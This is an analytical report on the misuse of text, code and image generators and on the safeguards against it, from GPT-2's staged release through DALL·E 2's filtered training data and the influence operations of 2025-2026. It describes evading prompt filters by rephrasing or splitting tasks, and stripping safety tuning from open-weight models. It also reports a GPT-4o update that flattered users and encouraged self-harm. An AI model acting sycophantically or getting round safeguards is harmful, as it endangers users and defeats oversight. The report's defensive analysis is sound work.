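# Misuse of image, text and code generators: which policy concerns carry over from one to another

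## Three kinds of generator and the points where use can be restricted

A generative model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large collection of examples and produces new material of the same sort. The American company OpenAI developed three well-known early ones. GPT-3 (2020) wrote text, Codex (2021) wrote computer code and DALL·E 2 (2022) made pictures. According to OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022), the company first built its rules and detection systems around the dangers it expected, such as misleading political content from GPT-3 and malware from Codex. With DALL·E 2, the worry was more about sexual, violent or deceptive pictures.

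Policymakers and developers regularly have to write rules for a new kind of generator based only on experience with older kinds. They therefore need to know whether a concern or safeguard that made sense for one kind of output, or *modality*, also makes sense for another.

### What goes in and what comes out

A text generator takes in a piece of text, the *prompt*, and continues or answers it. GPT-3 was trained on a wide range of internet writing, including news, poetry, chat and question-and-answer pages, so one model could do many tasks. A user could get it to do a new task by putting a few worked examples in the prompt.

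An image generator such as DALL·E 2 turns a description into a picture. Users can also upload an existing image and ask for variations on it, or brush over part of it and describe what should go there instead. Uploads have their own policy consequences because a photograph may show someone other than the person who uploads it.

A code generator takes in text and produces text. OpenAI made Codex by fine-tuning GPT-3 (training the finished model further on a smaller dataset) on a large body of programs. OpenAI's researchers had noticed that GPT-3 could sometimes turn a programmer's comment into the code it described. Codex did this far better and could also explain code in plain language. Its best-known use was in GitHub Copilot, an assistant for programmers.

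Code differs from other text because a computer can run it. A program can affect the machine that runs it even if nobody reads the code, whereas a misleading paragraph has no effect until somebody reads and believes it. Programmers can also test code by running it against a set of checks, and developers use this in training. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, describes a method that rewards a model for answers that a check can confirm are correct, and gives mathematics and code as the typical uses. No comparable check exists for whether an essay is persuasive or a picture is pleasing. This is some reason to expect coding skill to improve quickly, and to be wary of any verdict on code generators based on what they could do in a particular year.

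Image, text and code generators are no longer three separate products. GPT-5, for instance, processes text, images and audio, and the same chat window may return an essay, a drawing or a program. The discussion below therefore groups generators by what they produce.

### From training data to monitoring

The earliest place to restrict use is the training data. A training-data filter removes chosen material before training, so that the model learns less about it. An image generator trained on pictures of nudity can produce sexual images of real people, so OpenAI removed sexual and violent pictures from DALL·E 2's training set. The datasets are too big for people to review in full, so a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) selects what to remove. It misses some harmful items, which lowers its *recall*, and removes some harmless ones, called *false positives*.

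How well filtering works seems to depend on what the developer wants to remove. In *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the experiments so far and conclude that filtering can remove much of a model's knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little against simpler tendencies such as toxicity. They leave open whether it would work for hacking, since attackers and defenders use much of the same knowledge.

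Developers can next restrict use through fine-tuning. They have people rate a model's answers and train it towards the highly rated ones, or they collect successful attacks and train the model to resist them. Training against attacks requires an example of each kind of failure, so attackers tend to find new failures before developers can address them. Unlearning methods try to suppress a single ability the model already has, such as making photorealistic nudes. Fine-tuning can also make a model more attractive to customers. OpenAI's customers much preferred the versions of GPT-3 that it had tuned to follow instructions, and those versions were also less likely to produce harmful or false text.

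A prompt filter checks a request before the model answers it. Some filters look for forbidden words and others use a classifier. Early filters were crude. Anderljung and Hazell (2023) report in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* that DALL·E 2 rejected a request for an image of Joe Biden announcing a campaign in a funny hat. Users can get round a prompt filter by rephrasing the request, or by splitting a harmful task into steps that each look harmless. An image generator also needs a rule for uploads. OpenAI at first let people upload and alter pictures of themselves, then decided this was among the riskier parts of the system and stopped it.

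An output filter checks the finished item, so it can catch harm that the wording of the request concealed. It probably works better on images than on code. A classifier can often detect sexual or violent content from a picture alone, but a program that searches a network for weak points looks the same whether its user owns the network or means to break into it. Such a program is *dual use*, and judging whether it will be misused requires information that isn't in the code.

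Access rules govern who may use a model and how they reach it. A developer can keep a model private, offer it through its own app, or offer it through an API, an interface that lets other people's software send requests to a model that stays on the developer's machines. OpenAI's *Best practices for deploying language models* (2022), a joint statement with the developers Cohere and AI21 Labs, lists rate limits and the approval of applications among the ways to enforce usage rules. A customer who wants to generate ten times as much text may have to explain why. Some developers also check customers' identities.

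Finally, monitoring means watching what people do once they have access. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* describes classifiers that check for violations in real time, backed by human reviewers, and an option to switch off a tool for accounts that show signs of misuse. Monitoring can pick up patterns that a filter on single items would miss, such as one account sending thousands of messages that are each acceptable on their own.

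### What survives the release of open weights

All of this changes when a developer publishes the model's weights, the numbers set during training that determine its output, because anyone can then run the model on their own machine.

Prompt and output filters are the easiest safeguards to remove. They are separate software, so a user can leave them out. In early versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator with open weights, this meant deleting a few lines of code. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* that such filters still prevent accidents and put off unsophisticated users. The framework comes from Concordia AI, a Chinese safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models.

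Once a model's weights are public, its developer can no longer monitor its use centrally or withdraw it. Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. When outsiders found in April 2025 that an update had made GPT-4o flatter users and encourage self-harm, OpenAI restored the earlier version. It cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model downloaded more than three million times a month.

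The developer can restrict access only before publishing the model's weights, but it can release the model in stages. Z.AI gave its GLM-5.3 model first to vetted security partners, then to a wider group and through an API, and published the weights last. After publication, restrictions depend mainly on the websites that host models, which can require identification or remove a harmful version. But copies circulate, and Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on an original model often don't carry over to altered versions that users re-upload.

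Safety fine-tuning is part of the weights, so it remains when they are copied, but a user can train it away. A small number of harmful examples may be enough, and an attacker can get the model itself to write them. Unlearning is fragile too. Researchers have undone leading methods by fine-tuning on as few as ten examples unrelated to the suppressed subject. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. They think this kind of protection can at best make tampering laborious.

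Both groups treat the training-data filter as the most durable layer, because a downstream user cannot reactivate knowledge the model never learned. But a user can still put the missing information in the prompt or let the model search for it, and a determined user can train the model on new data about the subject. Some filters also don't work; one study found that the filtering it tried on gpt-oss was ineffective. The order of durability is still fairly clear, but a developer has to choose the training-data filter before seeing how anyone uses the model.

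### Misuse and unintended harm

Anderljung and Hazell define misuse as "the intentional use of AI to achieve harmful outcomes", which excludes accidents and incompetence. They concede that what counts as harmful is partly a political question. The 2022 statement by Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs makes the same distinction. It lists spam, fraud and astroturfing (passing off an organised campaign as spontaneous public opinion) as misuse, and bias and the tendency to write insecure code as unintentional harm.

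Misuse and harm from faulty output are easiest to confuse in code generators. Someone who asks for a program that steals passwords is misusing the generator. A web designer who asks for an ordinary login page and publishes it with a security hole is not, though passwords may still be stolen. The two problems need different safeguards. A prompt filter might stop the thief's request, but it would have no reason to block the designer's, and banning the designer's account would not fix the security hole. Testing, warnings and human review help the designer, but they would also help the thief produce a working program.

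### Three senses of transfer

To say that a concern "carries over" from one modality to another can mean three things, and it helps to give them names.

A *recurring harm* appears in more than one modality. Political deception is an example. OpenAI worried that people would use GPT-3 to mass-produce misleading tweets, and it blocked the names of well-known politicians in DALL·E 2 for a similar reason.

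*Carried content* is material of one modality contained in another. For example, an image generator can draw a page of legible instructions for a crime. The harm comes from the text, but a text filter may never check it because it is inside an image.

A *shared safeguard* works in more than one modality. OpenAI's moderation model for developers is a partial example, because it scores both text and images for harmful content but some of its categories cover only text. *Upgrading the Moderation API with our new multimodal moderation model* explains that at launch the model could judge images in six categories, all to do with violence, self-harm or sex. The category for advice on wrongdoing did not cover images, even pictures of written instructions, and neither did the category for sexual content involving minors. OpenAI's current guide still tells developers to check which categories apply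 to text, images or both, and directs approved organisations to a separate classifier for images of child sexual abuse.

That last example also shows that a concern can carry over in one sense but not in another. The sexual exploitation of children is clearly a recurring harm, yet the safeguard for text did not simply extend to pictures.

### Brundage's comparison of 2022

Miles Brundage, then OpenAI's head of policy research, gave an early side-by-side comparison of the three generators in a podcast interview on 2 August 2022, SuperDataScience's *A.I. Policy at OpenAI*. He had worked on the release of GPT-2 and GPT-3 and was helping to open DALL·E 2 to more users at the time. The comparison was his opinion, and he worked for the company that sold the models, but he had an unusually good view of how people used them.

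Brundage compared models by their capability, who has access to them, and the strength of their mitigations against misuse. DALL·E 2 was very capable and tightly restricted, and access to it was growing fast. Rival image models with published weights were open to everyone with practically no restrictions, but they were less capable. Brundage expected that highly capable, widely accessible models with few mitigations would eventually arrive, and thought society should prepare for them. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion that same month.

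The axes do not include modality. It came up when the host, Jon Krohn, asked whether code generators were as worrying as image or text generators. Brundage thought they were not, because natural language is in some sense more general than code and it is easier to think of ways it can go wrong. The second reason is weaker than it sounds, since what people find easy to imagine is a poor guide to what will happen. Brundage made a similar point about GPT-3 later in the interview, when he said that OpenAI had focused on disinformation but then also encountered medical spam and racist role-play, which it had not foreseen on that scale.

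Brundage said that OpenAI had looked into malware for Codex and that it "didn't seem to be like a huge deal at that level of capability". This judgment applied to the Codex of 2022, and Brundage added that more powerful models would need watching. By early 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* could cite a competition in which an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software.

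Brundage worried more about reckless or naive reliance on generated code than about misuse. People were used to assuming that a human with some common sense had written the code they were reading. A model might have misinterpreted the request, or might reproduce bugs because it was trained on so much buggy code. Brundage thought it fair to compare generated code with what people would otherwise have written, rather than with perfect code. This ranking of unintended harm above misuse is the reverse of how most people talked about image and text generators. To test it, one would need to know how much insecure code the generators added, and how much they added to what attackers could already do (their *uplift*).

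Brundage also held that safety is hard to add at the end, and that a developer can worry less about what users will type if its image model has never learned what a nude person looks like. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) later gave this some support. It compares three generations of Stable Diffusion and finds less sexual use downstream where the developer had filtered sexual images out of the training data. That is a correlation across three models, and the same study cites the Wan2.x video models as a sign that some filtering is not enough. Brundage was also speaking of a model that OpenAI kept on its own machines, where no user could retrain it, and of subjects that a classifier can recognise in a picture. The interview leaves open whether early removal helps as much with dangerous knowledge in text or hacking skill in code.

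## GPT-2 and GPT-3: text, disinformation and spam

### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a text generator, and showed samples of its writing but declined to publish the full model. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists four malicious uses the company foresaw: writing misleading news articles, impersonating people online, automating abusive or fake social media posts, and automating spam and phishing (messages that trick people into giving away passwords or money).

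GPT-2's writing was uneven. About half of its samples were reasonable on subjects that the web covers heavily, such as Brexit, and it sometimes made mistakes such as describing fires burning under water. But it was already fairly easy to steer. After OpenAI's researchers fine-tuned it on Amazon reviews, they could specify the star rating and product category of the review they wanted.

OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2 compared generated text to deepfakes, which are realistic fake pictures and videos of real people. Deepfakes had given the public a reason to doubt what it saw, and OpenAI thought people would now need to become more sceptical of what they read. It also suggested that politicians might consider penalties for misusing text generators, as some had proposed for deepfakes. The comparison is loose because people often treat a photograph as proof that something happened, but anyone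 could already write a false sentence, so the main risk from GPT-2 was that false text would become easier to produce.

OpenAI published a version of GPT-2 with 117 million parameters (the model's weights, whose number is a rough measure of its size). It withheld the full model, which had 1.5 billion, along with the training data and training code. It said it wasn't sure this was the right decision and acknowledged that other researchers could reproduce the work, but it wanted to allow time for discussion. In May 2019 it made the delay part of a procedure called *staged release*. It published a version with 345 million parameters, shared two larger ones with partners in AI and security, and planned to study the effects of each step before taking the next. It considered, among other things, how easily people could get coherent text from each size of model and how soon somebody else would build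 an equivalent.

MIT Technology Review reported later in 2019 that OpenAI considered both the staged release and the research partnerships worth repeating. OpenAI released the full GPT-2 model that November. A staged release can slow a model's spread, but the developer cannot undo any stage.

### GPT-3 and its threat analysis

OpenAI did not release GPT-3's weights. From June 2020, outside developers could use the model only through an API, which was at first open to only a small group. According to OpenAI, the company reviewed what customers meant to build and limited how much text they could generate and how fast. The API let OpenAI cut off one customer and go on serving the rest, whereas with GPT-2 it had to decide in advance whether the model was safe to give to everyone.

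*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, contains a threat analysis that is calmer in tone than the 2019 announcement of GPT-2. OpenAI's researchers added less obvious misuses to the earlier list, including fraudulent student essays, abuse of legal and governmental processes, and pretexting (inventing a story to get information out of someone). They argued that many of these activities depend on people who can write well enough, so a good text generator would remove a bottleneck.

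The researchers had also been monitoring forums where people discuss misinformation tactics, malware and computer fraud, looking for attempts at misuse. They found plenty of discussion of misuse after GPT-2's first release, but fewer experiments and no successful deployments since. The discussion tended to follow press coverage. State-backed groups don't discuss their plans in public, so the researchers consulted professional threat analysts, who had seen no discernible change in these groups' operations since GPT-2. Because the full GPT-2 had by then been public for about six months, this is decent evidence that a model of that quality was not much use to propagandists, whatever one thinks of the decision to delay its release.

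The researchers suspected that malicious groups would take more interest in language models once the models became consistent and easy to steer. They described a disinformation bot that writes sensible posts 99% of the time and nonsense 1% of the time. The bot saves labour, but a person still has to check its posts, which limits how many it can send.

### Could people tell generated news from real news?

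The paper also reports an experiment on how well people detect machine-written news. The researchers took 25 headlines with subtitles from the website newser.com and had GPT-3 and several smaller models write an article for each, averaging about 200 words. Each model first received three earlier news articles as examples. A program selected the outputs so that nobody could pick the best ones. For each model, around 80 people in the United States then read the headlines, each followed by either the human-written article or the generated one. They rated each article on a scale from "very likely written by a human" to "very likely written by a machine", with "I don't know" in the middle.

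Accuracy was the share of correct answers, excluding don't-knows, so guessing would give 50%. Participants scored 86% against a deliberately bad model, which the researchers included to check that people were paying attention. They scored 76% against the smallest normal model and 52% against GPT-3 (95% confidence interval 49% to 54%). In a second test, which used 12 Reuters stories and generated articles of about 500 words, accuracy against GPT-3 was again 52%. Participants did worst on a GPT-3 article about a split in the United Methodist Church, which only 12% identified correctly.

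The participants knew that some of the articles came from a machine, so ordinary readers would presumably be no better at spotting them. The experiment is weaker evidence about disinformation, because nobody measured whether readers believed the articles or changed their minds. GPT-3 also had no access to the facts behind the headlines, so it invented details, which would be unacceptable to a newspaper but might not bother a propagandist. The result does show that a machine could write short news articles well enough to pass as human-written, and the paper puts the energy cost of generating 100 pages at a few cents. Neither finding shows whether the cost of writing had been holding propagandists back.

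### Georgetown's tests by task

Researchers at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) studied disinformation more directly, and OpenAI gave them free access to GPT-3. Their report, *Truth, Lies and Automation* (May 2021), divides a disinformation campaign into six tasks and assesses GPT-3 on each. People usually wrote the prompts and, for the harder tasks, chose among GPT-3's outputs.

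GPT-3 did best on short messages. Given a set of tweets denying climate change, it produced more of them with little human help. It easily imitated the style of QAnon, an American conspiracy theory, though the researchers couldn't say whether such posts would attract followers. Within minutes, a person working with GPT-3 could write credible messages aimed at particular racial or religious groups, for which the model used stereotypes and racist language.

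GPT-3 had more trouble with longer stories. The researchers gave it headlines from the *New York Times*, the *Epoch Times* and the *Global Times* and asked for articles in the style of each paper. According to CSET's own classifier, GPT-3 matched the *New York Times* only 52% of the time. Extreme headlines controlled the output better than neutral ones. GPT-3 did reasonably well at rewriting an Associated Press story with a new slant, but the researchers described that test as small.

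The researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 rather than GPT-3, and this greatly improved the style of its output. One of them, Andrew Lohn, said in Breaking Defense's *Researchers Warn Of ‘Dangerous’ Artificial Intelligence-Generated Disinformation At Scale* (2021) that the fine-tuning took a much smaller dataset and half an hour of training. So on this task GPT-2, an older model that anyone could download, did better after fine-tuning than GPT-3, which was behind OpenAI's access controls.

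The most alarming result came from a survey in which the share of people opposed to sanctions on China doubled after they read five short messages written by GPT-3 and selected by humans. It is hard to know how much weight to put on this, because a share can double from a low starting point and people scrolling through social media often don't read messages as survey respondents do.

The researchers did not think GPT-3 could run a disinformation campaign by itself. Axios' *The disinformation threat from text-generating AI* (2021) quotes their judgment that no existing system could replace all of the Internet Research Agency, the Russian organisation that tried to influence the 2016 US election. They expected the main gain to be scale, because operators could try many versions of a message. They also called their results a low-end estimate, since a hostile government would have more money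 and fewer scruples. They advised targeting the fake accounts that spread a campaign's messages rather than trying to identify who or what wrote the text.

### What OpenAI had found by March 2022

After offering GPT-3 to customers for almost two years, OpenAI reported that it had stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse it. These actors wanted it for much more than political disinformation, including the medical spam and racist role-play that Brundage later mentioned in his interview that August.

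OpenAI did not publish numbers for each kind of misuse. It said that some kinds were more common than it had expected, which doesn't mean they outnumbered political cases. It had at first looked mainly for political content, so it is hard to attribute the surprise to where it was looking. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slow to deal with some misuse because it had no clear policy on it.

OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's outputs because it expected influence operations to use the model to write long misleading articles, which people had written by hand in earlier operations. It later ran a pilot study of long-form generation and found that the caps had little effect on violations of its policies. It came to think that short posts that amplify misleading content, or increase engagement with it, could be the greater risk.

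The length caps did little because a racist remark or an advertisement for a fake cure fits in a few sentences, and someone who wants a long article can ask for it in parts. Georgetown's tests also found that GPT-3 was strongest on short messages. Rate limits seem better suited to spam because they restrict how many messages a customer can produce rather than how long each one is. OpenAI found that they also helped honest customers control their spending.

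The company also had regrets about GPT-3's training data. It initially thought of the model as an internal research project, not a product, and filtered out toxic text less aggressively than it might have. For later models, it built classifiers to detect content such as hate speech, violence and erotica, and used them to clean the data.

Stricter filtering might have made GPT-3 less likely to engage in racist role-play, although the experiments that Casper and colleagues reviewed suggest that filters do little against toxicity. It would hardly have reduced the medical spam, because text that advertises a pill looks much like any other advertising. Other researchers later tried removing dangerous technical knowledge, which is a different task with a more clearly defined target.

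By March 2022 OpenAI had also dropped the waiting list for its API, saying it had become more confident that it could detect and respond to misuse. This shifted its approach from restricting access toward monitoring how customers used the API.

### Influence operations in 2025 and 2026

Developers now regularly publish reports on the misuse they have stopped. These are probably the best public record of how propagandists use text models, but each company sees mainly the misuse of its own system and chooses which cases to publish. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers seven areas of harm, including influence operations and fraud, from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic describes its cases as the most notable and novel ones, not typical misuse.

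OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups of accounts that likely originated in China. One posed as ordinary Americans and blamed data centres for rising electricity bills. The other criticised American tariffs and technology policy, and its members often asked ChatGPT for batches of short, colloquial comments, much like the task GPT-3 had excelled at in 2021. Both groups also made images for their posts. The first asked for code to automate logins on several social media platforms as well, so a single operation used text, image and code generation.

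Most of the posts OpenAI found had little or no visible engagement. The company rated the activity Category One on the Breakout Scale, a six-level measure of how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. ChatGPT had refused to write personal attacks on Li Ying, a Chinese dissident whom the first group was targeting.

OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (August 2026) describes a more elaborate effort involving the International Burke Institute, a supposed community of experts with a website full of academic articles. The operators used ChatGPT mainly to write social media posts promoting the site. OpenAI checked 36 of the site's articles and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere on the internet, some with the wrong author's name attached. The operators may have copied articles rather than generated them because copying was easier or because real scholarship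 made a better disguise. Typical posts drew few views, but the campaign's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category Three.

Another Russian operation, which targeted Latin America, had far more reach. OpenAI exposed it on 8 October 2026 in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026), OpenAI rated it Category Five, the highest of any operation it had disrupted. Yet the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports for an unknown superior, and in most cases OpenAI did not see them use it to make campaign content.

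The operation presented itself publicly as a research centre, which employed people in Latin America who apparently didn't know whom they were working for. Antoniuk (2026) notes in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* that much of what the centre published appeared to be those employees' own research. The operators did use ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. They also told a superior that news outlets had picked up their false stories, but they had a reason to exaggerate.

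An Iranian operation exposed at the same time comes closer to what OpenAI feared in 2019. Bot Mutiny reports that the operation placed almost 100 articles under fake bylines. The operators did gain access to readers, but they did so by inventing journalists, which propagandists could do long before GPT-2.

Requests to edit reports recur in several of these cases and are hard to police. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (February 2026) described a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked for help planning a campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations. Such a request resembles ordinary office work, and a prompt filter strict enough to stop it would also block many innocent requests. OpenAI also learned from such requests how large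 the Chinese effort was.

### Fraud and automated accounts

The public evidence on fraud is thinner. OpenAI's June report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), covers ten cases, including deceptive employment schemes and a likely task scam from Cambodia. In a task scam, criminals offer easy paid work online, then demand money before the victim can collect the supposed earnings. Anthropic found recruitment scams in Europe, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).

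Reach is a poor measure of harm from scams, because a scammer can make a living from a handful of victims, while propaganda fails if nobody reads it. Fluent messages in the victim's own language also help a scammer, who has to keep a conversation going, more than they help someone posting slogans. To judge how much text models help scammers, one would need to know how much money victims lost and how much the same gangs took before they had the models. A list of banned accounts doesn't provide either figure.

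Some operators now also use models for more than writing. *Anthropic Details Misuse of Claude AI in Influence and Fraud Campaigns* describes a commercial "influence-as-a-service" business, uncovered in early 2025, in which Claude made tactical decisions for more than 100 bot accounts as well as writing content. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) reports that attackers in general are increasingly moving from simple prompts to groups of autonomous AI agents.

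### Was the fear overstated or early?

The evidence counts against the idea that easily generated text would by itself produce effective disinformation. The operations OpenAI describes seem to have struggled more to find an audience than to produce text. The Chinese groups could generate as many comments as they liked, but almost nobody responded. The Russian operation with the widest reach depended on a front organisation and unwitting local staff. Georgetown's advice to concentrate on fake accounts looks sound five years later, and a limit on output length would not have hindered any of these campaigns much.

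OpenAI's researchers wrote in 2020 that low- and mid-skill actors were not an immediate threat, but that this depended on how reliable the models were. Models are now far more reliable, and the network of 100 bots roughly matches the researchers' worry about a bot that needed less human checking. Their concern about phishing and pretexting has held up better than the one about fake news articles, since a fraudster can reach people one at a time. The early warning seems to have been more accurate about the labour of running an operation than about how powerful the generated text would be.

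The evidence is also too incomplete for confident reassurance, since the known cases come largely from people who used an American company's model and got caught. Some carry on elsewhere, as OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) shows. It describes a Russian group that came back after OpenAI exposed it in 2024 and tried to use other companies' tools to make videos. OpenAI also noted that China's own strategy for such operations emphasises Chinese open-weight models run locally. Developers never receive the prompts sent to locally run models, so they cannot report them.

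## DALL·E 2: filtered training images and banned prompts

OpenAI came to regret filtering GPT-3's training data so lightly. For DALL·E 2, which it began previewing to outsiders in April 2022, it removed sexual and violent pictures before training. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), 23 outside researchers had red-teamed the system in February, meaning that they tried to make it produce harmful output, and one of their main suggestions was to start with trusted users only. At first, only about 400 people got access, including OpenAI's staff and board members, and none of them could use the pictures commercially. By contrast, OpenAI had offered GPT-3 to paying developers while scholars were still studying its biases.

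OpenAI also published a system card describing the model's risks, tests and safeguards. In a passage that the AI Incident Database quotes, the company warned that people could use such models to deceive, and that the models could change how people judge whether content in general is authentic.

### How OpenAI built the filter

OpenAI researcher Alex Nichol described the company's training-data filter in the post *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* (2022). DALL·E 2 was trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet, which OpenAI filtered with classifiers it had trained itself.

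The researchers first wrote a specification of the two categories they wanted to remove, graphic violence and sexual content. They then collected a few hundred examples of pictures that did and didn't belong in each category. That is far too few for a reliable classifier, so they added more through *active learning*, in which the current classifier's behaviour determines which pictures people label next. They used one kind of active learning to reduce the number of pictures the classifier wrongly flagged and another to reduce the number it missed.

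To reduce false positives, OpenAI set the classifier to flag almost everything that might be harmful, then had people label the flagged pictures. Most were harmless, so the labellers saw fewer disturbing images, and the new labels trained the classifier not to flag similar harmless pictures. But this method could not find harmful pictures that the classifier had missed.

To find those, the researchers trained hundreds of versions of the classifier, each time holding back some of the labelled examples, and noted which harmful pictures the classifier tended to miss. They then searched the unlabelled collection for similar-looking pictures and had people label them. If the classifier had trouble with black-and-white photographs of wounds, for example, the search would find more of them to train it on.

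Finally, OpenAI ran the finished classifiers over the whole dataset and removed every picture that scored above a chosen threshold. It set the threshold to favour recall, which removed nearly all the harmful pictures but also many harmless ones. It reasoned that it could teach the model more later by fine-tuning, but would find it much harder to make the model forget something. Later unlearning methods have proved fragile, which suggests this judgment was sound.

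The filter removed about 5% of the dataset, which must have been at least ten million pictures. Most of them did not violate OpenAI's content policy.

To check that the filter worked, the researchers trained two copies of GLIDE, an earlier OpenAI image generator, with the same settings, one on the full dataset and the other on the filtered one. When prompted for explicit or graphic pictures, the filtered model generally produced less of that content. This is better evidence than the comparison of three generations of Stable Diffusion, because the two models differed only in their training data. But OpenAI gave no figures for the reduction, and it tested GLIDE rather than DALL·E 2 itself.

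### Fewer women

In arguing for a strict threshold, OpenAI treats a false positive as a lost image that someone can restore later. It overlooks the possibility that the filter will remove some kinds of harmless image much more often than others.

The researchers noticed this when they gave both GLIDE models the prompt "a ceo". The unfiltered model drew more men than women, and the filtered model drew almost only men.

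They suspected two causes. Pictures of women on the internet may be sexualised more often than pictures of men, in which case even a perfect filter would remove more pictures of women. The classifiers may also have been biased and flagged harmless pictures of women too readily.

The filters processed only the pictures, but the researchers could measure their effect by counting words in the captions. After filtering, the word "woman" was 14% less frequent and "man" was 6% less frequent. If the two words had been equally common initially, "woman" would have fallen from 50% of their combined uses to about 48%. That shift is small compared with the imbalance in a set of pictures where almost all the chief executives are men. Either the losses were much larger in some kinds of picture than the overall count shows, or the generator exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

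Vox described a choice between two harms to women. Leaving sexual pictures in the training data could hurt women disproportionately, but removing them made women appear less often.

### Correcting the balance

OpenAI responded by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had disproportionately removed. Nichol's post gives the example of a dataset with 100 pictures each of cats and dogs, from which a filter removes 75% of the dogs but only 50% of the cats. That leaves 25 dogs and 50 cats, and a model trained on them would probably draw too many cats. Training works by reducing a number called the *loss*, which measures the model's errors. Doubling the loss on every dog picture has the same effect as including each one twice, so the 25 dogs count as 50, the same as the cats.

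In a real dataset nobody knows in advance which kinds of picture need a higher weight. OpenAI therefore trained another classifier to guess whether a picture came from the unfiltered dataset or the filtered one, drawing equally from both. Let *u* be how common a kind of picture is in the unfiltered dataset and *f* how common it is in the filtered one. By Bayes' rule, the probability that such a picture came from the unfiltered dataset is u/(u + f), and the probability that it came from the filtered one is f/(u + f). Dividing the first by the second gives the weight:

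P(unfiltered|image) / P(filtered|image) = u/f

Multiplying the filtered frequency *f* by this weight gives back *u*, the original frequency. If the classifier puts the probability that a picture is from the unfiltered dataset at 0.8, the probability that it is from the filtered dataset is 0.2, and the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4. The picture is four times as likely to turn up in the unfiltered data as in the filtered data, so it should count four times.

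The formula also gives the right weights for the cats and dogs. Dogs fell from half of the dataset to a third, so their weight is 1.5, while cats rose from half to two thirds, so theirs is 0.75. A dog picture therefore counts twice as much as a cat picture.

The method needs a classifier that isn't too accurate. Every picture in the filtered dataset has passed the filter, so a classifier that had learned the filter's exact rule would give them all the same weight, which would correct nothing. OpenAI used a simple classifier built on a small version of CLIP, a model that matches pictures with captions, so that it would detect only broad categories.

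The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered model with the new weights, and on the biased examples it behaved much more like the unfiltered one. Most of the keywords they checked also moved back towards their original frequency. For "man" and "woman", the post gives reductions of 1% and –1% after reweighting, against 14% and 6% before. Earlier, however, it gives 14% for "woman" and 6% for "man", so it is unclear which word ended up slightly rarer and which slightly more common. Either way, the gap between them shrank from eight percentage points to two.

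Reweighting aims only to make the filtered model no more biased than the unfiltered one, a limit OpenAI acknowledged. The unfiltered model already drew too many male chief executives. Reweighting also doesn't restore the variety of the pictures that were filtered out, because it only makes the model learn more from those that remain.

### Removing duplicates

OpenAI also removed some pictures regardless of their content, because earlier versions of DALL·E 2 sometimes reproduced a training picture exactly, which OpenAI called *regurgitation*. This could infringe copyright or expose a private photograph. The harm is mostly unintended, though somebody could also try to extract pictures on purpose.

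The researchers took 50,000 captions from the training data, had a model generate an image for each, and sorted the results by how closely they resembled the original image. They inspected the closest matches by hand and found a few hundred true copies, less than 1% of the total. Almost all were simple graphics, and all had many near-duplicates in the training data. For example, the dataset might contain the same drawing of a clock showing one, two and three o'clock.

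To fix this, OpenAI found groups of similar pictures and kept one from each. Comparing every pair of pictures would have taken hundreds of quadrillions of comparisons, so OpenAI divided them into 1,024 clusters of similar pictures and looked for duplicates only within each cluster. On a test sample, this found 85% of the duplicate pairs but missed those split between clusters. The researchers therefore clustered the pictures in five different ways, which together found 97%.

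Deduplication removed almost a quarter of the dataset, about five times as much as the filter for sex and violence. The researchers worried that this would make the model worse, since a model needs to have seen a clock at three o'clock to draw one. But when they trained one model with duplicates and one without, people who compared the results slightly preferred the one without. When the researchers repeated the test with the 50,000 captions, they found no copies, even after comparing each new picture with the whole training set.

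A developer can discard a lot of redundant data without much loss. OpenAI's content filter removed only 5% of the images, but it caused difficulty because of which images it removed. Deduplication is also a good candidate for a safeguard that image and text generators could share, because researchers had already found that language models tend to memorise text that appears many times in their training data.

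### Banned prompts

The training-data filter covered only two categories, but OpenAI's content policy covered many more. *DALL·E 2 Prompt Engineering Guide* (rendo1 and luc, 2022) reproduced the policy for fellow users. It banned making, uploading or sharing anything that wasn't G-rated, the American film rating for all audiences. Banned content included violence, nudity, hate, harassment, self-harm, illegal activity and shocking material such as bodily fluids. The policy also banned spam, pictures about the treatment or prevention of disease, and pictures of politicians, ballot boxes, protests or anything else that might influence politics.

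Some of these bans seem to carry over concerns about text generators, though this is a guess because OpenAI did not explain each category. It had found people using GPT-3 for medical spam, and it had worried about political deception since GPT-2. The political ban certainly covered much more than deceptive images. It prohibited an honest illustration of a polling station as clearly as a forged photograph of ballot-stuffing, presumably because a filter can detect a ballot box more easily than an intention to deceive.

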